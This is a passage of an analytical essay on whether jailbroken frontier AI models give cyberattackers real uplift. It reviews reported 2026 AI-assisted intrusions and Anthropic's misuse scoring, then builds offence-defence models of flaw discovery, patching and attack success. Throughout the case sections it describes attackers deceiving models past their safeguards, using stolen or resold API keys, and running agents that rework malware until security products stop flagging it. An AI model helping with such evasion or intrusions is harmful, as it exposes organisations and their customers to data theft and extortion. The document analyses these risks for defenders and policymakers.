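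The link to China is an inference. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous end-to-end AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* reports that notes in the recovered files were in Simplified Chinese, the standard written form in mainland China. Dream did not name a group, and the ministry's statement did not mention China.

It is also uncertain whether the attackers needed a jailbroken frontier model. They used Hermes and OpenClaw, two open-source platforms that let a model use tools and divide up long tasks. Such platforms can run on a commercial model with safeguards or on an open-weight model, so their use doesn't show which kind the attackers had. ThreatCluster's *China-Linked Hackers Conduct First Autonomous Cyberattack on Taiwan Using AI* (2026), a summary of other outlets' coverage, says that the attackers deceived the model to get past its safeguards. If so, the model had some safeguards,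 but many open-weight models do too.

The attackers stole passwords and personnel files, which spies have long sought. Their speed and the number of systems they attacked at once were more unusual.

### What attackers did with Claude in 2026

Anthropic's most detailed record of misuse, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The hackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no cyberattack that used Fable or Mythos.

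Several of the groups used stolen API keys, which are codes that let a program use a model on a customer's account.

| Attackers and targets | How they got Claude | What the AI did | What people did | New or only faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, probably from the state-linked group Midnight Blizzard. More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Not stated | Ran much of the phishing, sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, and rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Directed the intrusions and adjusted the automated system | Familiar attacks, but much faster recovery from detection |
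| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, criminals who steal data and demand payment. Many companies and their customers | Partly with keys stolen from victims | Searched for passwords, explored networks and copied data. In one operation it did nearly all the work | Set general goals and extorted the victims | Faster: some thefts took a few hours |
| A Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates. About 50 organisations | Accounts that Anthropic later banned | Looked for unknown flaws in security products, wrote exploits and gathered intelligence, sometimes while its users were away | Built the system, read its output and joined in some intrusions | Found previously unknown flaws |
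| Russian-speaking criminals. About 30 AI companies in four days | Partly with stolen keys | Tested many targets at once and attempted break-ins | Chose the targets and set the limits of each task | Repeated one successful approach quickly |
| One French-speaking activist. 42 organisations in and around European politics, at least 14 of which the activist got into | Stolen keys, for a month | Helped to write an exploit, managed other agents and built a search engine for the stolen data | Chose the targets and published the results | One undocumented flaw; otherwise one person doing a team's work |

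Claude's training should have made it refuse nearly all of this, so most of these attackers presumably got past its safeguards. To find out whether that gave them any added capability, someone would have to repeat their work with the best open-weight model available at the time, as Anthropic did with other models after the Amazon report.

At least two of the attackers knew of software flaws that defenders didn't. Anthropic concludes that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, but that is fair only as a description of the types of attack. The activist's undocumented flaw worked on at least four websites. The Chinese-speaking group identified more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in one month. Some of those may not have been real, since AI-generated findings often fail closer checks, as curl's maintainers found. However, the group confirmed several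 others, in a major security product, in its own laboratory. Models much less capable than Mythos could evidently help attackers find new flaws.

The Russian group's case shows that AI can be a serious threat even if it only makes attackers faster. Detecting malware used to give defenders time, because the attacker had to rebuild it by hand. This group's agents checked whether security products had flagged its malware and, if so, kept changing it until the products no longer flagged it. Anthropic thinks a capable attacker could, at least in theory, do this faster than defenders can write new detections.

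In several of the most serious cases, a person directed every step, so more autonomy did not always mean more harm. Agents mainly reduced the labour needed to attack each victim, which makes it worth targeting organisations that were previously too small or obscure.

Some attacks outside Anthropic's records were much clumsier. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes JadePuffer, an extortion case that the security company Sysdig uncovered. The AI agent rewrote exploit code in 31 seconds and continued the attack. Crystal Morin of Sysdig thought that somebody with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same. But an analyst at another company noted that the model might have invented the address for the ransom payment, and that the agent had not encrypted the data in a recoverable way. A novice with an agent can apparently destroy a company's data without profiting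 from it.

In a case in Argentina, an attacker named a healthcare organisation and asked an AI agent for a way in, without telling it how to find one. The agent found and exploited a flaw in 90 minutes. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described the case at a conference in November, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). CrowdStrike is following dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Many of these groups don't need to jailbreak the newest frontier model because, according to Loui, they do well enough with older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

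### Stolen and resold access

Criminals go to a lot of trouble to steal access to Claude, which suggests that free models are not good enough for them. The Russian-speaking criminals in Anthropic's report evidently thought a better model was worth having, since they tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. All of these attempts failed.

Thefts of ordinary keys have other possible explanations. A thief can sell the key, run attacks at the victim's expense, or hide malicious requests among the real customer's. Open-weight models are free to download, but large ones need expensive computers, so a stolen key may be cheaper even when the models are equally good. The thefts therefore show that access to Claude is valuable, but not that Claude can do things free models can't.

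A thief with a stolen key still has to get past the model's safeguards, but the misuse is harder to detect because the requests appear to come from a legitimate company. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a stolen key for about three weeks, and the activist used several for a month. Some of the ShinyHunters break-ins took two or three hours, so a ban after three weeks limits the number of victims but comes too late for the first ones.

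Resellers make bans even less effective. They sell discounted access to models, often using stolen keys, and replace each key when its owner cancels it. Attackers can therefore keep using models with safeguards despite repeated bans, provided they can still get past those safeguards.

People who buy AI access from unofficial sellers can't be sure which model they are using. Anthropic found one group that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details. An attacker who bought from this group could believe that Claude had done the work, and investigators who relied on that attacker's notes or messages would make the same mistake.

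### How Anthropic scores misuse

Developers need some way to tell an account that asked for a little bad code from one that ran a break-in. Guru and colleagues scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account could get up to 100 points:

- **Threat, up to 35 points:** how clear the user's bad intent was, how skilled the user seemed and how hard the user tried to avoid detection.
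- **Vulnerability, up to 35 points:** how far the model could help with the requested harm, and how easily the user could automate the work through that version of the product.
- **Impact, up to 30 points:** the actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement, as classifiers and investigators judged them.

GTG-1002 scored 100, while the average was 46.8. Most users had asked for help with preparation, and 560 of the 832 accounts (67%) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, and those accounts averaged 56.4 points.

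The number of techniques a user tried did not predict the score well. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of attacks, and several low-risk users used more. Skill was also only weakly correlated with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). This is consistent with AI letting less skilled people do dangerous things, but Claude graded users' skill from their prompts and use of tools, and errors in those grades would also weaken the correlation.

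The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. If the accounts were split evenly between the periods, the margin of error on this 22.6-point rise is about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Selection is a more serious problem, because Anthropic chose accounts for which it had enough detail, and it acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise. Accounts also presumably score higher when the model is more able to help, so the average score could rise without any change in the attackers.

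The score's main shortcoming for this question is that it has no baseline. Someone who uses Claude to write malware that a free model writes equally well could score as high as someone who gets help that only Claude can give. That is reasonable when Anthropic is deciding which accounts to investigate first, but it means a high score is not evidence of high uplift.

Anthropic's September report defines uplift as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than without it, so its baseline is no AI at all, as in RAND's trial. By that definition, the activist who got into 14 organisations alone had a huge uplift. The uplift might have been small if the baseline were the best open-weight model the activist could have used instead.

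### The rise in autumn 2026

Government agencies see attacks involving any model, including ones that no developer monitors. On 24 November 2026, three officials at the UK's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Their post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerns software that runs AI agents through an attack and was intended for authorised testing. According to CyberScoop, the officials said attackers were combining this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The effects on victims ranged from outages to compromised systems.

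The weaknesses were all familiar, and the victims could have fixed them earlier. The officials said that the agents' tools gave typical attackers no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). They still called the overall effect an uplift, because agents work faster, search more thoroughly, learn from their failures and cost little to run. Anthropic's severity scale is similarly ambiguous.

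The FBI says that both criminals and state-backed groups use one such program, Artex. It was reportedly used in an October attack that compromised the European Commission. This kind of software is easy to detect for now because it probes so many things so quickly, but the NCSC warns that future versions may be harder to detect.

The timing of the rise suggests that attackers did not need a model as good as Mythos. The NCSC dates the rise from September, but Moonshot didn't publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro until 4 November, so the open models attackers were using at the start must have been weaker. Attackers could also have jailbroken stronger models through resold access, and the NCSC's figures don't separate the two. But the attacks relied on known weaknesses, for which a frontier model would have added little.

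On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive warned that the UK might soon face an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that vulnerability discoveries were surging but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency said that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. Both statements could be true if attackers were using AI on old weaknesses and ignoring most of the newly published ones, or if agents were replacing some attacks that people used to carry out by hand. The agency may also have received reports of the September incidents late.

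Other governments have reported increases. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate rose from under 7 reports to about 52. AI probably played a part in many of the breaches, but the figures count breaches of every kind, and one attack on a shared service provider can lead many of its customers to file reports.

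The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned on 19 August about hackers using AI. AI Safety Newsletter's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* connects the warning with suspected Iranian attacks on American and British infrastructure. On 5 December, Newsweek reported an FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. These warnings are good evidence that the problem is widespread but poor evidence about jailbreaks, because a victim's logs can show that requests came at machine speed without showing which model sent them.

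### Attacks missing from the records

A developer's threat report can only describe people who used that developer's models. Anthropic acknowledged this in the GTG-1002 case, where it could see only what the group did with Claude. Nobody has a comparable view of a group running an open-weight model on its own computers. Because companies monitor guarded models and report on their use, published case studies will make these models look more important to attackers than they are. Anthropic also chose its September cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical.

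Victims' reports have different gaps, because an organisation can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed, and the most skilled espionage may stay hidden for years. The fast, noisy attacks that the NCSC describes are easier to detect, so the agency's records probably capture a larger share of them than of careful attacks. Investigators have also become more alert to signs of AI, which would raise the count of AI-assisted attacks even if attackers were using AI no more than before.

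AI may make the records less reliable. Investigators often connect separate attacks by recognising the same malware in each. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its collection of malware, which the security company Bitdefender sorted into seven families. Analysts told CyberScoop that hackers increasingly build new malware for each operation. If that continues, investigators may mistake one group for several, or fail to identify the attacker.

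These gaps affect how much we can conclude from the absence of Fable and Mythos from Anthropic's September cases. The finding is encouraging, but Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about nine weeks by the end of August, including the three days before the export order. The strength of the evidence also depends on how good Anthropic's monitoring is. If the company had a 50% chance of catching each serious operation, independently of the others, it would have about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of missing all of five operations, but a 50% chance of missing a single one. That chance would probably be higher for a skilled state-backed group that took care to stay hidden. Anthropic's finding is therefore good evidence against widespread use of a jailbroken Fable in attacks that summer, but weak evidence against its use by one careful group.

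## Theory: when offence could outpace defence

GTG-1002 is the only well-documented case in the attack records in which a jailbroken model was probably far ahead of the open-weight alternatives. Neither this one case nor theory is enough to predict what would happen if someone fully jailbroke a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, but theory can show what the outcome would depend on.

Most of the theory concerns the offence-defence balance, which is how easy attacking is compared with defending when both sides have the same technology. The idea comes from the study of war, where it described how easily one army could take another's territory. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give two ways to measure it. The first is how much an attacker must spend, relative to the defender, to reach a given level of success. The second is how well the attacker does when the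 ratio of their spending is fixed.

A jailbreak changes who has the technology, which is separate from the offence-defence balance. While a developer's safeguards hold, vetted defenders have a strong model and attackers don't. After a full jailbreak both sides have it, and how much trouble the defenders are in depends on the balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use the term in several senses, including how much damage attacks do. It suggests asking how AI will shift the balance instead of which side the balance favours.

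### Why attackers might gain more

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter et al., 2025) predicts that frontier AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to block all of them. A tool that is right 95% of the time may therefore be good enough for an attacker, but a defender with an equally accurate tool is harmed by every attack the tool misses and every harmless program it blocks.

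But an attack rarely ends with getting in, and a defender who notices any later stage may be able to stop the rest. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites the scholar Rebecca Slayton, who thinks the "one way in" argument is too simple and that the balance depends on what it costs each side to build and manage a capable organisation. A bank that watches its internal network has far more chances to catch an intruder than a firm where one stolen password opens everything.

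Failed attacks are also cheap. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal who wants the most profit from thousands of victims and doesn't care who they are. If an attempt costs *C* and a success earns *L*, attacking pays whenever the success rate is above *C* ÷ *L*. For example, if an attempt costs $50 in computing and a success earns $10,000, the criminal makes money when more than one attempt in 200 succeeds. If each attempt instead needed $2,000 of skilled labour, more than one in five would have to succeed.

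This argument is stronger for open-weight models than for jailbroken ones, because a jailbreaker whose attempts look suspicious may lose their account. If half of attempts end that way and a new account costs $500, the average cost of an attempt rises from $50 to $300, and the success rate needed to break even rises from 0.5% to 3%.

Guo and colleagues also argue that attackers can use a new flaw faster than defenders can repair it. Hospital systems, for example, take 471 days on average to install a patch. Delays vary, however, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) notes that suppliers of cloud software can install patches for their customers automatically. AI might also speed up testing and configuration, although Guo and colleagues found no research on using it to install security patches.

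Finally, AI could favour attackers by increasing the volume of attacks. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* says that many security programmes rely on "attacker scarcity", the assumption that few people can carry out a sophisticated attack and that they will choose valuable targets. A software company with 50 employees, for example, has been fairly safe because expert intruders went after more valuable targets. If AI makes expert work cheap, such companies become worth attacking, and larger ones get more alerts than their analysts can check.

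AI can check alerts too. Woodward and Rogoyski report that companies that monitor networks for customers have cut investigation times from hours to minutes. If a firm gets ten times as many alerts but AI cuts the time for each from two hours to ten minutes, its total workload falls by a sixth, while a firm without such tools has ten times the work. The volume argument is therefore convincing for organisations that can't automate their defences, and much less so for those that can.

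### Why defenders might gain more

Defenders can search a program for flaws before its release, and before attackers have an equally good model. Once users install a patch, no attacker can exploit the flaw it repairs. Although Irregular warns about volume, it thinks the race favours the side that builds up structural improvements, because each layer of defence reduces what attackers gain from further effort.

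One objection is that software keeps changing, and new features and some patches introduce new flaws. A patch can also direct attackers to a similar flaw in nearby code. Murphy and Stone describe a 2025 case in which Microsoft patched SharePoint, its file-sharing software, and Chinese state-backed attackers began using a similar, unpatched flaw within days. Defenders could reduce this risk by having a model look for related flaws before publishing a patch.

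In the longer term, Guo and colleagues think defenders could use AI for formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program has certain properties. This can rule out whole classes of flaws, so attackers gain nothing by searching for them with a better model. Formal verification has been too expensive for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took tens of person-years. AI could make such proofs much cheaper, but a proof covers only the properties someone thought to specify, and it doesn't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

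### What happens when both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe tested the defenders' argument with a simple model. A program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The attacker can use only the ones the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

usable flaws = *A* × (1 − *D* ÷ *N*)

Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides have equally good tools. If each side finds 10, the attacker has about 9 that the defender missed. If better tools let each side find 50, that number rises to about 25. It falls back to about 9 when each finds 90, and to zero when both find everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Better tools help attackers at first because two searches that each find only a few flaws rarely find the same ones. Further improvements help defenders because they leave fewer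 flaws that only the attacker has found.

They find the same pattern in ground warfare. A wall along half a border is much less than half as useful as a complete one, because an attacker can go around it.

In this model, a jailbreak raises *A* but does not change *D*. Suppose it lets the attacker find 50 flaws instead of 10. If defenders have already found 50, the number of usable flaws rises from 5 to 25. If they have found 90, it rises from 1 to 5. Both increases are fivefold, but the first adds 20 usable flaws and the second only 4. A head start therefore helps defenders most when they use it to search thoroughly.

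The model assumes that the program gains no new flaws, that each unit of effort finds the same number of flaws, and that attackers and defenders search independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed the last two assumptions and found that the basic pattern still held. New code is a bigger problem, since defenders reach the favourable stage only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them. Murphy and Stone cite a forecast that AI will produce "a larger number of more complex products to defend". They expect AI review to reduce flaws per line, but don't say whether that will offset the extra code.

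The model also treats a flaw as closed once any defender has found it. In practice it stays open on every system without the patch. To allow for this, let *p* be the share of systems that have installed the patches:

usable flaws on an average system = *A* × (1 − *p* × *D* ÷ *N*)

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable flaws if everyone patches | Usable flaws if half of systems patch |
|---|---|---|
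| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 21 | 25.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 70 | 21 | 45.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

If attackers and defenders search equally, better tools for both eventually help defenders only if *p*, the share of systems that get patched, is above one half. At or below one half, better tools for both always help attackers, however good defenders become at finding flaws. The real threshold will differ, because attackers don't search at random and can't use every flaw they find. But the calculation shows why progress in finding flaws may do little for organisations that are slow to install patches.

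### How often two people find the same flaw

If attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaws, defenders can repair hundreds and hardly reduce the number attackers can use. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, the security researcher Eric Rescorla made this argument in 2005, because he thought attackers were unlikely to have found any particular flaw that a defender found.

The best-known evidence for his view is RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), in which Ablon and Bogart studied a private collection of zero-day vulnerabilities and their exploits. Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* reports that there were more than 200, and that a quarter became public within a year and a half while another quarter lasted over nine and a half years. On average they lasted 6.9 years. CyberScoop reported that other people had found 0.87% of the flaws after 90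 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years.

At those rates, a defender who spent three months searching for an attacker's secret flaws would find hardly any. But the figures come from one collection that may be unusual, and Ablon warned in a talk, also called *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, that they apply only to similar collections. RAND could also see only flaws that became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that this doesn't measure how often rival intelligence agencies find the same flaw and keep it secret. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Herr, Ablon and colleagues, called public research on zero-days sparse.

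The overlap between searches also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws exist. If two independent searches each find 100 flaws and have 5 in common, the total is about 2,000 (100 × 100 ÷ 5). If they have 80 in common, the total is about 125. Low overlap therefore suggests that defenders are far from finding them all. High overlap does not prove that few remain, because both searches may have covered the same easy places and missed the same difficult ones.

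RAND's data end in 2016, when people did most of the searching, and AI could increase or reduce the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that searches with highly optimised tools might overlap more than searches by people, which would help defenders. Guo and colleagues suggest the opposite, because a model's output is partly random and two searches of the same program may find different flaws. Attackers could then use the flaws they find while defenders are repairing others.

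Some recent cases show that AI finds flaws that other people know about. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in July 2025 Google's agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in the database software SQLite that only attackers knew about, in time for a patch. Projects had also fixed some of the flaws Anthropic found before Anthropic reported them, and duplicates in Anthropic's ledger show that Claude models sometimes find the same flaw again. These cases don't give a rate comparable to RAND's 5.7%, because nobody has published how many flaws both sides could have found.

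The overlap is especially important for jailbreaks, because defenders may have already used the same model. If two runs of the same model mostly find the same flaws, the jailbreaker will mostly find flaws that defenders already know about, and will have to rely on targets that haven't installed the patches. An equally capable model from another company could then be more dangerous, because it might find different flaws. A developer could test this by running one model twice and a rival model once on the same code, then comparing how many flaws the two models share with how many the repeated runs share.

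### Efficacy uplift

An attacker needs more than a list of flaws. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected yearly damage from a type of attack by multiplying four factors:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They use "efficacy uplift" for the effect of AI on the third factor:

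efficacy uplift = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success without AI

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of its separate steps, each conditional on the attacker having completed the one before. A jailbreak that helps with many steps can therefore be much more valuable to an attacker than one that helps with a single step. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, so that about 6% of attempts succeed. A jailbreak that raises one step to 90% increases the overall success rate to about 11%, an efficacy uplift of 1.8. If it raises all four to 90%, about 66% of attempts succeed, and the uplift is 10.5.

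Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateurs sending phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. They compared attackers who used little or no AI with those who had unrestricted use of the best models of autumn 2025. AI raised the chance of success in seven scenarios. The exceptions were state espionage and a type of data breach. A hypothetical model that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks gave more uplift than the 2025 models in every scenario except espionage, where the two were about equal. More skilled attackers did not consistently gain more or less than others.

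These results are estimates, not measurements of attacks. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. For the other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The simulated experts were much more cautious than the humans about quantities such as the number of attackers, and their estimate of the rise in total damage was sometimes less than a tenth of the human one. In some scenarios AI seemed to reduce the damage, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline figures. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.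 The method is more useful than its results because people who disagree about the danger have to say which factor they disagree about.

Their baseline, like the one in RAND's randomised trial, is too low for judging a jailbreak. The uplift from the jailbreak alone is

jailbreak's efficacy uplift = uplift from the jailbroken model ÷ uplift from the best available alternative

If a jailbroken model makes an attack six times as likely to succeed as it would be without AI, and a free model makes it five times as likely, then using the jailbroken model instead of the free one makes success only 1.2 times as likely.

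### What it costs to lose the lead early

Finding, patching and lead time fit together in one calculation. Let *f* be the share of dangerous flaws that defenders find before attackers gain a capability, and *p* the share of systems that have installed the patches by then. The chance that a given flaw is open on a given system is

exposure = 1 − *f* × *p*

In an example with invented numbers, defenders find 80% of the dangerous flaws first and 70% of systems have the patches, so exposure is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%. If a jailbreak gives attackers the capability early, when only 20% of systems have the patches, exposure rises to 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 84%. The jailbreak doesn't raise exposure if an open-weight model already offers the same capability.

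The 44% and 84% figures belong to different dates, so the jump between them can mislead. People keep installing patches after the jailbreak, so exposure still falls to 44% by the time attackers would have got the capability without it. The harm occurs in the months between, when attackers would otherwise have had no such capability. If patching proceeds steadily, they can use the average flaw on 64% of systems during that period. A developer who closes the jailbreak quickly prevents most of that harm.

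The result also depends heavily on *f*. If defenders find only 10% of the flaws that attackers will find, exposure is 98% with an early jailbreak and 93% without one. Patching then makes little difference, because most of the dangerous flaws have no patch. If RAND's low overlap still applies, defenders gain much less from lead time than the first example suggests, though each month of delay still postpones the attacks.

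The effect of an early jailbreak also depends on how the network is built. Suppose three independent flaws could affect it, each with a 44% chance of being open, or 84% if the jailbreak comes early. If any one of them lets an attacker reach the valuable data, the chance that at least one is open is 82%, or nearly 100% with an early jailbreak. If the attacker needs all three in sequence, the chance rises from about 9% to 59%, so a layered network that was fairly safe loses most of that safety.

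### When a jailbreak tips the balance

A jailbreak can help an attacker a little without making any attack succeed that would otherwise have failed. The calculations above suggest five conditions under which it would make a large difference:

- **It is broad and reliable.** It has to work on most steps of an attack and go on working, because one weak step limits the whole chain.
- **No equal model is available.** Otherwise the jailbreak's own efficacy uplift is about 1, and attackers lose nothing when the developer closes it.
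- **It comes before the patches are in place.** The extra exposure depends on how many systems are still waiting for patches that they would have had by the time attackers caught up.
- **Attackers can pay for the computing.** This hardly limits attacks on ordinary networks, but long searches for new flaws may cost far more, which is part of the CNAS argument about rising costs.
- **The targets can't adopt AI defences.** A target that searches its own systems with the same model and patches quickly can keep pace with the attacker.

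The first two conditions are close to strict requirements. If the jailbreak is too narrow to help, or if a free model does as well, how slowly the victims patch makes no difference. The other three are matters of degree. Even fairly good defences may not stop a rich attacker, and an attacker with little money may still succeed if the target has no defences.

The conditions also change at different speeds. A new open-weight model can remove the second condition within months, while an organisation may need years to overcome the fifth.

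### Organisations that lag in security

Murphy and Stone wrote their paper about the organisations that meet the fifth condition. In their view, arguments about the offence-defence balance are mostly about companies like Google, which can spend heavily on security and change their systems quickly. "Trailing-edge organizations" have old software and too few security staff, and install patches late. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had trained staff in security within the past year.

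In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, if a defender finds no flaws, the attacker can use every flaw the attacker finds. Better tools can't help such a defender, because the defender doesn't use them.

Murphy and Stone argue that these organisations have escaped attack mainly because skilled attackers are scarce. Low security spending then looks sensible, since a year without an attack gives managers no reason to raise it. AI could change this by doing work that used to need a person and by letting less skilled people attack. It may also make attackers harder to identify, partly because an agent that works around the clock doesn't reveal its user's time zone. People who were deterred by fear of arrest may then attack.

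AI also gives slow organisations less time to fix published flaws. One of the two writers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, to build working exploits for several serious published flaws within hours, using only their public descriptions and the code's change history. Attackers can also use AI to work out which organisations run the vulnerable software. A company that only now matches today's best defenders may therefore still be too slow.

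Two attacks in 2017 show how much damage slow patching could do even before AI. The WannaCry malware spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about two months earlier. It infected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. The credit-reporting company Equifax learned of a critical flaw in March and patched most of its systems within days, but missed one old application. Chinese state-backed attackers got in through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the breach. An audit years earlier had found eight problems with how the company handled patches and recommended automating the work, but Equifax hadn't fixed them.

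Murphy and Stone accept that AI will also help defenders, and consider four ways it might do so:

| Help from AI | Why organisations that lag may gain less |
|---|---|
| Writing patches faster | Suppliers usually write patches quickly already. The delay comes when customers install them |
| Checking code before release | Most of the code they run already exists, and AI was worse at reworking old code than at writing new code |
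| Listing every device and program | It would probably have found Equifax's forgotten application, but someone has to connect it to each organisation's unusual systems |
| Spotting intruders on the network | They expect defenders to win this contest eventually, but only with enough investment |

Some of these judgements are out of date. The second is based on models from 2025 or earlier, and AI now does far more programming. The point about installation is less out of date, since organisations were still slow to install patches in autumn 2026.

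Murphy and Stone also consider whether an organisation could reasonably delay spending on defence until attackers notice it. They give three reasons against waiting. If many organisations are attacked at once, they will all try to hire the same few experts. Modernising old systems takes months or years, during which more attackers can get in. And customers bear much of the cost of stolen data, so waiting may make sense for the company but still be bad for everyone else.

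They want each organisation to put one senior person in charge of security, measure how long patches take to reach every machine, and keep a complete list of its systems. They also recommend checking suppliers' security records and using AI to review code. They suggest that governments pay for security audits of small firms and let people sue companies that lose their data through negligence. Most of these measures are old, and the difficulty has always been getting people to apply them.

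The rise in attacks that the NCSC reported in autumn 2026 fits their prediction, since those attackers used familiar weaknesses. Other evidence suggests that skill was not the only limit on attacks. Mosk found no clear rise in exploited flaws at the Glasswing firms despite the extra disclosures. Criminals also have to negotiate ransoms and launder the money, and a better hacking model helps less with those tasks.

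Murphy and Stone assume that attackers can get a suitable model, either by jailbreaking a safe one or by finding one that already complies. A model that already complies is enough for most of the organisations they describe, so these organisations meet the fifth condition but usually not the second.

The targets that could meet all five conditions are harder to break into but no better able to use AI. An example would be a regional water company that installs its patches and separates its networks, but depends on control software from a small manufacturer. If nobody has searched that software with a strong model, it may contain flaws that an open-weight model can't find but a jailbroken frontier model can. The water company can't repair the software itself, so it would benefit more from the manufacturer having vetted access than from having that access itself.
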